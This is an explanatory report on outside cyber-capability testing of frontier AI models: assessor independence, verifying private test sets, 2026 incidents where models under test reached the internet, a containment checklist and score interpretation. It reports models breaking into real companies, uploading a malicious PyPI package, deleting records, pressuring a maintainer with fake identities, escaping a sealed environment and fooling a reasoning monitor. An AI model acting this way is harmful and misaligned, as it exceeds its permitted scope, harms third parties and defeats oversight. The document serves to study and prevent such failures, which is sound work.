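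These replies are good evidence of OpenAI's conduct so far, but they don't show what would happen if a finding threatened a launch. METR warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Either side can end an informal understanding. METR can also risk printing such a warning at the top of its report, whereas Irregular, which depends on a few large clients, includes no similar note in its posts on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

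An assessor that expects a review may also soften its draft in advance. A note in Irregular's post on GPT-5.5 describes OpenAI's "High" risk rating as "a conservative deployment posture", which sounds more like the developer's view than an assessor's finding. Irregular may believe this, but the description deserves little weight when readers don't know who proposed the wording.

The reasons for secrecy justify removing particular details, such as a model's inner workings, the solution to a task or an unpatched flaw, but not letting the developer veto the conclusion. A better contract would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to mark such details for removal. The assessor could then publish the rest and state whether the deletions affected its conclusions, as METR did in its report on four developers.

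### Ways to reveal part of a private test

The simplest remedy is to publish a sample task. Irregular did this in December 2025 with a challenge called Spell Bound, in which the attacker must forge digital signatures. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* explains the mathematics in enough detail for a cryptographer to judge how hard the challenge is. The signature scheme uses pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *x*² − *Dy*² = 1, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*. The designers chose a square, *d*², for *D*. The left side then factors into (*x* − *dy*)(*x* + *dy*), so a single number, *x* + *dy*, can stand for each pair. This turns an unusual problem into a well-studied one that existing software can solve in minutes at this size.

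GPT-5.2 Thinking found the weakness by its 21st turn but needed about 400 more to get the software working. The run cost less than $20. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, usually found the weakness but failed to build a reliable attack.

A sample like this proves that at least one task is as hard as Irregular says, but not that the others are, since the firm chose which one to show. Publishing the explanation also makes the task unreliable for testing later models, which may have trained on it.

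Assessors could release tasks once they retire them. Outsiders could then look for broken graders and easy shortcuts, and rerun the tasks on any older models still available. This would show what past scores had measured, but too late to affect those models' releases. Irregular has published an outline of the malicious-employee scenario it withdrew, but not the scenario itself. No specialist assessor seems to have released a whole retired suite. One reason may be that old tasks reveal their designers' habits, which could help models on the tasks still in use.

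Another option is to publish a cryptographic hash of the test set before testing starts. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If the assessor later shows the files to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody altered the tasks after seeing the results.

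A fingerprint would be particularly useful for FrontierCyber because its contents change. OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges and for GPT-5.5 on 205, and explains that not every device was available for every test. This is plausible, but an auditor with a fingerprinted list of the planned challenges could check which ones had dropped out. Irregular already records a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules for each evaluation, so fingerprinting would add little work. For a physical phone, Irregular could fingerprint a description of the model, software and settings, but not the phone itself.

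An assessor could also fingerprint each task separately and let an outsider pick one at random for publication. The fingerprint would prove that the task belonged to the original set, and the random choice would stop the firm from showing only its best work. Neither method would reveal whether the firm had left out failed runs or a model had trained on the tasks. No assessor appears to publish such fingerprints, even though they take almost no effort to produce.

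A trusted third party could establish more by examining the tasks and records under a confidentiality agreement and publishing an opinion on whether they support the reported result. METR has done something similar with Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly undermine the company's work. It published reviews in October 2025 and March 2026, and for the first it read the report without Anthropic's redactions. No such inspection of specialist assessors' hacking tests seems to be public.

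An inspector would be hard to find, because it would need enough hacking expertise to recognise a bad task, and a rival firm with that expertise could copy the good ones. AISI would qualify, except that it has done research with Irregular. The inspector would also need the right to publish an unfavourable opinion without the developer's approval. Otherwise, readers would have the same reason to doubt its opinion as to doubt the original report.

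## How models under test reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned more than usual about confidential tests because developers had to explain why their models had attacked real companies. Between January and July, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real systems during tests that Irregular had built or was running. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the connection was open. AISI also had an incident in late July, on ranges it had deliberately connected to the internet.

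### The incidents in the order they became public

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had escaped from an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on July 23, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

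In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the model's fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's longer September report adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account doesn't mention any deletion.

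Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry removed it within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

The third case involved an internal research model. After losing contact with its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

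OpenAI heard from Irregular on July 29 and disclosed its case on August 4. One of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI did not name the model or say when the run took place.

Meta confirmed a similar case the same week and blamed Irregular for the model's internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) identifies the model as a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, which changed a real website's database during a test in early July. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit, so the attack is little evidence of the model's ability.

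Anthropic disclosed its fourth case on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less than the others but doesn't consider it more severe.

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had also entered real systems, at three companies, in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Google says the model stopped each time, and it reportedly retrieved no information.

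Google had kept quiet because it saw the episode as mistaken identity rather than misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). This is a weak reason, because Irregular's other customers needed to know that its test environments were open, whether or not the model had bad motives.

Nobody has published a total number of victims. Irregular writes that different models attacked the same real domain, so adding up the developers' figures could count the same victim more than once.

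### How the models got out

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The open connection is therefore the one cause they shared, but the models reached the internet by different routes. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model's own environment was connected directly to the internet. The research model routed its traffic through the target machines, which were online. Mythos 5 found credentials during its task that gave it internet access. A tester who checked only each model's starting machine might have found the first route but missed the other two.

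Anthropic's prompts also wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so a model that found a real website had a reason to treat it as part of the exercise. Irregular points out that its instructions never told a model to attack the real domain. That is true of the scenario with the shared name, but Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

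In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the false prompt and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it partly retracted this. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

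Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package in every replay only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised the company as real and assumed that attacking it was allowed.

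These replays used edited transcripts and simulated responses, so the percentages may differ in real tests. They are still good evidence that an honest prompt alone might not have stopped Mythos 5.

Unreachable targets also contributed, although they have received less attention than the shared name. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company. The research model was still working on its target when the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that run with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Many of these runs might have ended harmlessly if the models had a working target or permission to stop.

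The shared name explains why some models picked a particular company, but not why they could reach it. The name apparently played no part in the PyPI incident or in the research model's choice of victim.

### Where the accounts differ

In its account, published in August, Irregular agrees with Anthropic about the open connection and the shared name, but the two companies describe the scale of the problem very differently.

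| Question | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| How many scenarios were involved? | Three different ones in the July report alone | One |
| How many incidents were there? | Four, with seven runs in all | No total, and the disclosures "are not materially separate incidents" |
| Why was the internet open? | A misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration | Unintentional access, which its chief executive later called a setup error |
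| What does the models' behaviour show? | Biased reasoning and recklessness, worst in Mythos 5 | Nothing particularly notable about any one model |

If only one scenario was faulty, withdrawing it would solve most of the problem, and Irregular has disabled the one with the shared name. If several were faulty, every test on the same infrastructure needs checking. Anthropic's account is better supported, because it describes three different tasks in detail and Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run. Irregular's post is mainly about the shared name and doesn't explain how the PyPI case or the scan of 9,000 targets could belong to the same scenario.

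Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argues in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, and that an outsider could not disprove anything in Irregular's post. He gives three possible explanations for the shared name: human oversight, an obscure domain, or someone registering the domain after the designers chose the name. He says only one can be the actual cause, which goes a little too far, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure domain. But he is right that checking names again later mainly helps with domains registered after the name was chosen.

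The Record reported that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected third parties. Irregular did say in its post that it ensured they were notified, but it gave no dates.

It is still unclear who was responsible for closing the connection. The word "misunderstanding" suggests that the companies had different expectations. An anonymous source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. If the tests normally ran online, someone had to turn off the connection for a customer whose prompt said there was no internet access, and each side may have thought the other had done it. This would fit both companies' accounts, but it rests on that one source.

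Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation at a Bloomberg conference in London on November 3. According to EconoTimes, he said that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests, that the firm was under time pressure, and that it corrected the problem that day. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the known incidents ran from January to early July. The time pressure is plausible, since the firm typically finishes an assessment in two or three days.

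#### What Irregular did not disclose

On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. The firm said it had "no current open issues" but would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. It also did not answer when asked whether it was looking for more incidents.

Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified all relevant developers in late July, so it had probably already told Google when it declined to answer Martin. It may have declined because a confidentiality agreement barred it from naming a client.

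One sentence in the August post is harder to excuse. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing, out of respect for their processes, but Google did not comment publicly until September 18. Irregular may have meant only the customers that planned to comment, but most readers would have concluded that there were no others. The post even mentions a model that strayed to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. Irregular doesn't name the model, but the incident resembles Google's account of Gemini.

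Irregular has also promised a white paper on how to run cyber tests safely. EconoTimes reported on November 3 that the paper still had no publication date, three months after the first announcement. Until it is published, Irregular's advice to other testers is the short list of lessons in its August post.

### Why nobody noticed for months

None of the developers has reported catching an attack while it was happening. Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old transcripts, and the others seem to have learned of theirs through Irregular.

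| Model | When the attack happened | How the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | While preparing transcripts for METR in August | September 9 |
| The three other Claude models | April or later | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Gemini | May | Apparently from Irregular, late July | September 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Apparently from Irregular, late July | First week of August |
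| An OpenAI model | Not disclosed | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 |

When Anthropic published its first report, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The attacks were rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Claude attacked real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500.

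A random check of a small sample would almost certainly have missed the six bad runs. If a reviewer read 1% of the runs, or about 1,410 transcripts, each bad run would have a 99% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all six would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 39% of the runs, or roughly 55,000 transcripts. The attacking runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so nobody could read that many by hand.

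Finding one of the six bad runs would not have revealed the others. In four of the six, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and the 1% sample had only a 1% chance of including the PyPI run.

For its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a batch from environments that also had internet access, and that batch included the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but nothing else of similar severity.

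Anthropic is therefore fairly unlikely to have missed another serious case, although Claude may have misjudged some of the 9.2 million. The other developers have published less about their searches. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of a single model's activity, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents from its July report. The live monitors introduced since then, which block actions before they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A newer monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after a run missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A monitor therefore shouldn't rely only on the model's account of its actions.

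The simplest check is to monitor network traffic. Software struggles to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, but in a test meant to run offline, it only has to flag any connection to an outside website. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, experts quoted by CNBC thought monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests. Flagging every outside connection doesn't work for tests that are supposed to be online.

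Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular made the setup error, but its customers also had the transcripts and could have found the problem sooner.

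### AISI's incident, with internet access on purpose

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

In ten of those runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

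Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are far higher than the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first review. The two reviews aren't directly comparable, because AISI looked at one difficult exercise with an open internet connection, while Anthropic's total covers many tests. Still, the difference suggests that misbehavior may not be rare when testers give models a hard task and internet access.

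A familiar problem, a faulty prompt, was part of the cause. In some runs, it led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the model could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but didn't explain how the model could use the internet.

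AISI noticed its incident much sooner than the developers did theirs. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. This was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test. AISI also published the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes, which The Record contrasts with Irregular's post.

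AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and a review of how it designs its tests. On October 1, AISI reported that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and called them the first phase of the work. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access and check that a model can solve each task in the intended way.

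These controls will probably still be needed as models improve. In July, Anthropic suggested that its newer models might behave better, because only the research model had stopped after recognising a real target. But when Anthropic replayed the end of that run, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Later results are mixed. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, also in simulations, attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models.

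### Whether tests need internet access at all

Irregular still defended controlled internet access after the incidents because real attackers use the internet. They download tools, read documentation and look up newly published flaws, and a model that can't do the same may appear less dangerous than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's success with a bug fix that was 55 minutes old shows how much current information can help. AISI considered the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

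Critics see the Irregular incidents as a basic failure. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, says in the same article that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough. The Irregular cases support Mittelsteadt, because nobody had closed the connection, but the models in the Hugging Face breach escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, which supports Fredrikson's view.

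According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra offline and still found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the assessment couldn't measure how much more the model would have achieved online.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to run cyber tests offline by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope. This seems the right default, because most of the practical reasons for access don't require the whole internet. A tester can put the usual hacking tools, documentation and copies of recent security bulletins on a server inside the range. An open connection is worth the risk only if the test is meant to measure how well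 the model uses live information and someone can stop the run at once.

### A containment checklist

Anthropic's rules for outside testers, the lessons published by Irregular and AISI, and the details of the incidents suggest the following order of work.

1. Test every outbound connection before the first run. The tester should try to reach an outside address from the model's machine, from each target and with every set of credentials in the scenario, because the Claude models found three different ways out. Only the connection to the model itself should work. Anthropic also wants testers to let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

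2. Recheck all fictional names before each run. This includes companies, websites and software packages. For a company, the danger is that the name already has a real owner. For a package, the danger can be that it has none, since Mythos 5 was able to register the missing name itself. The tester could avoid some of these problems by registering the names first. Endings such as .test, which nobody can register publicly, are safer still but may reveal to the model that the target is fictional.

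3. Check that the task works, and give the model a way to stop. Someone should confirm that the target will stay online for the whole run and that the intended solution still succeeds. The prompt should include a command for reporting a broken task, with a promise that using it carries no penalty.

4. State the scope in the prompt as an instruction. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be wrong. The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and rule out everything else. It is also worth repeating during a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder immediately before a harmful step in replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time.

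5. Monitor each run live. The monitor needs to know the scope and should see network traffic and actions as well as the model's reasoning. It should be able to end a run without waiting for a person. Before the test, the tester should trigger it deliberately with a harmless outside connection to make sure that it works.

6. Agree in writing who notifies whom. The contract should name a contact on each side, set a deadline in hours and decide who tells the victims. It should also let the tester warn its other clients about a shared fault without identifying the client that found it. AISI discovered its incident on July 28 but told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it only on August 3. Irregular learned of Anthropic's findings on July 27 and told OpenAI two days later, which is better but still leaves time for many more runs.

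The first step would probably have prevented all the known Irregular incidents, and it takes much less work than live monitoring. It needs repeating whenever someone changes the network, because the change may open a connection that was closed before. Before the runs begin, a buyer should ask for the dated results of these checks and the name of the person who did them.

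## Reading the scores a firm reports

When a test has stayed inside its range, the assessor is left with a long list of runs that succeeded or failed. There are several ways to summarise the list, and the same runs can make a model look dangerous or harmless. Irregular published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and it is a good one to practise on because it mixes several kinds of score. The model solved:

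- 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, which are attacks on real products
- 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios, which are multi-stage attacks on simulated networks
- all 22 medium and hard Atomic Challenges, which test single skills, at least once

Irregular also gives an average success rate of 28% on the scenarios.

### Why 7 of 11 and 28% describe the same runs

The model solved seven of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, and 28% of all its runs succeeded. These figures are consistent because a scenario counts as solved after one successful run, even if the other runs fail.

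If Irregular ran all 11 scenarios equally often, the model succeeded in about 44% of its runs on the seven it could solve (0.28 × 11 ÷ 7), so it failed more often than not even on those. With ten runs per scenario, for example, the overall success rate of 28% means about 31 successes in 110 runs. The model never solved four of the scenarios, so all 31 successes came from the 70 runs on the other seven.

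The 44% is also an average. The model might have reached it by solving three scenarios in 95% of runs and the other four in 6%.

"Solved at least once" also depends on how many runs the tester made. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in each run, the chance that it fails all *k* runs is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per run | After 5 runs | After 10 runs | After 20 runs | After 50 runs |
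|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

A weak model might have a 5% chance of solving each of 11 scenarios on any one run. With five runs per scenario, it would solve two or three of them on average. With 50 runs, it would solve about ten. Its average success rate would stay at about 5%, because only the number of runs changed, but a reader who saw only the two counts would think the model had improved enormously.

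Irregular doesn't give the number of runs per scenario for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 28% average partly makes up for this, since it rules out the possibility that the model solved each scenario only once in 50 attempts. OpenAI does give the number of attempts for some of its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports four attempts per task on a test of taking software apart.

The missing number also matters for failures. If a model fails all *k* runs of a scenario, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 26% after ten runs, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved its only scenario in one of 20 attempts. If the tester had stopped after ten, the model would have had an even chance of scoring zero.

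### What 11 scenarios can support

A score of 7 out of 11 is also uncertain because 11 is a small number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 of 11, this gives about 35% to 85%. In other words, if Irregular had thousands of similar scenarios and had picked these 11 at random, GPT-5.6 Sol might be able to solve anywhere from a third of them to most of them.

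| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Share solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 11 scenarios | 64% | 35% to 85% |
| 22 of 22 Atomic Challenges | 100% | 85% to 100% |
| 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges | 10% | 6% to 15% |

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Irregular's designers chose attacks that they could build and that they and their customers considered important, rather than picking scenarios at random. No formula can measure how well those attacks represent the ones a company will face.

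Running each scenario more often would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate on these 11 networks, but it wouldn't add any networks to the sample. New scenarios are slow and expensive to design, and extra runs also cost money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that tests of AI agents are noisy and that repeating runs to make them more reliable multiplies the cost.

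The score of 7 out of 11 does show that GPT-5.6 Sol can carry out at least seven different multi-stage attacks from start to finish without help, at least some of the time. One success per scenario is enough to show this, provided the grader was right. But the score doesn't show that the model would succeed against 64% of companies, and it isn't enough to rank two models that are one or two scenarios apart. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not, which could easily be luck.

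GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios in September, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the same 10. That gap alone is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better. If it solved everything GPT-5.6 Sol did, the two models differed on three scenarios. With equally good models, all three would go to the newer one by chance one time in eight. FrontierCyber gives stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and the intervals for those results, 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%, are far apart.

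### Expected cost per success

An attacker who can try again cares less about the success rate than about how much a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or equivalently the cost per run divided by the success rate. If a run costs $2 and one run in 20 succeeds, the expected cost is $2 ÷ 0.05 = $40.

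Irregular's own examples come from two of its challenges, which it gave to a leading model in 2025:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford the $224 an attack costs, even though only 1.7% of runs succeed. Successful runs cost less than the average run because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs continued to the limit. A report that gives only the cost of a successful run leaves out the failed runs an attacker would also have to pay for. In the first example, this would make the attack look 78 times cheaper than it is.

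The expected cost is an average, so an attacker may have to pay more. At a success rate of 1.7% per run, an attacker needs about 175 runs, or $667, for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The estimate can also be very rough when successes are rare. The 4.16% in the second example looks like one success in 24 runs. If so, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $200 to $5,400. An assessor should give the number of successes next to the dollar figure.

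The result also depends on when the tester stops a run. Suppose runs that end at $10 succeed 10% of the time, so the expected cost per success is $100. If runs that end at $4 still succeed 8% of the time, an attacker who stopped there would expect to pay only $50. AISI therefore suggests calculating the measure at several budget limits. METR (2026) describes a related approach, in which the tester sets a target score and finds the lowest spending that reaches it. This approach gives no finite answer for a model that never reaches the target.

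*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an academic paper, proposed a similar measure for language models in general about eight months before Irregular's post. Irregular then connected the idea to particular attackers. The measure suits criminals who attack many poorly defended targets and lose little when an attempt fails. It is less useful for a spy agency trying to enter one well-guarded network, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route. The average success rate is more informative for that attacker.

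Irregular also recommends stating how much the tester spent on tasks the model never solved, since giving up after $10,000 is very different from giving up after $2. But its own reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only compare costs between models and contain no dollar amounts. Irregular found that a success cost about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more. It put GPT-6 Astra's cost at roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI says this estimate assumes the same price per token for both. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost three times as much, an attacker who paid full price would save nothing.

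### How SOLVE rates a vulnerability task

A count of solved tasks means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. Irregular published its first difficulty score, SOLVE, in February 2025. It covers tasks that require finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Irregular's later score, SOLVE+, rates whole scenarios.

Irregular's designers answer a set of questions about each task, grouped into four parts:

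- Code analysis covers how much code there is, how readable it is and how much of it an attacker could reach.
- Vulnerability discovery covers how complicated the flaw is, how many kinds of flaw are involved and whether they sit in one function or are spread across several machines.
- Exploit development covers how hard it is to turn the flaw into a working attack and deliver it.
- Expert knowledge covers any special subject the solver needs, such as advanced cryptography.

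Each part gets a score from 0 to 10. As in SOLVE+, the combining formula keeps the total close to the highest part score, so a task with simple code and a very subtle flaw is rated hard. Totals from 4 to 6.9 count as medium and those from 7 to 8.9 as hard.

Irregular checked the scores against a public hacking competition, DownUnderCTF 2023, in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It scored 16 of the challenges and compared the scores with the number of teams that had solved each one. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in the number of teams (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved each challenge. This is a good result, especially since the two competition measures accounted for only 88% of the variation in each other.

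However, the check used only 16 challenges, and Irregular chose them. The scorers also had to know each solution in advance, and the check would be more convincing if there were evidence that they had not seen the competition results. Irregular admits that experts may score the same task differently and that a task may be hard for people but easy for a model, or the reverse.

Irregular says leading AI developers had used SOLVE for 18 months by the time it published SOLVE+, but doesn't name them. The clearest public example is its own work for Anthropic. According to its *Publications* page, Irregular used SOLVE when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Irregular has also sorted its own challenges into five difficulty levels by SOLVE score.

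### Predicted difficulty on FrontierCyber

SOLVE can't rate FrontierCyber's attacks on current products, because nobody knows the solution beforehand. Instead, Irregular estimates before the runs whether each challenge is Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The results show that the firm has to calibrate these estimates afterwards.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
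| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular tested both models on the same set of challenges, and both did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly worse on the Easy ones than on the Hard ones, although differences this small may be chance. The difficulty bands clearly separate Easy from Hard for GPT-6 Astra, but they are a poor guide to what is hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success on a "Hard" challenge is weak evidence of a model's ability until the firm explains what made the challenge hard.

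The Elite band has only seven challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time, so the two zeros don't prove that Elite targets are out of reach.

If a firm calibrates by lowering a challenge's difficulty rating because a model solved it, models will by definition rarely solve anything rated hard. Irregular describes the June bands as predictions, so its published figures apparently avoid this problem. A buyer should still ask for the ratings from before and after the runs, with the reasons for each change.

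### Choosing the best harness

For its June FrontierCyber results, Irregular tried several harnesses and reported the success rate of the best one. This is sensible when the purpose is to measure danger, because attackers will also look for the harness that works best. The wrong harness can badly understate a model's ability. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's attack on a live network at first, but other models matched it once they were given a cheap harness.

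Reporting the best of several results tends to overstate performance, because the best result is often partly luck. Suppose three harnesses are equally good, and each solves any given challenge with a 10% chance. On a set of 197 challenges, the highest of their three scores would average about 12%. That exaggeration is small, but on 11 scenarios the same effect could add one or more solved scenarios to the score. A tester can avoid it by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

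The reader also needs to know how many harnesses the tester tried for each model. If the tester tried five with the new model and two with the old one, part of any improvement comes from trying more harnesses.

### Irregular's results since GPT-5.2-Codex

The table below lists the scores Irregular has published since December 2025. The GLM-5.3 result comes from *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). As of early December 2026, Irregular does not seem to have published a report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The three percentages for Atomic Challenges are average success rates in network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion, in that order.

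| Model | Atomic Challenges | Scenarios solved at least once | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79%, 80%, 49% | None | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 72%, 53% | None | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | "Strong", no figures | "Some" | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100%, 92%, 54% (published in June with GPT-5.6 Sol's) | More than GPT-5.4-Thinking | Not in its own report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | 98%, 91%, 56% | 7 of 11 (average 28%) | 19 of 197 |
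| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | 94%, 85%, 51% | 6 of 10 (average 27%) | 34 of 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, 100%, 52% | 9 of 10 (average 59%) | 86 of 226 |
| Muse Spark | 4 of 6 hard or expert tasks solved at least once | None | Not reported |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | At or above 75% | 1 of 10 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | No rates | None | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Not reported | 3 of 13 | Not reported |

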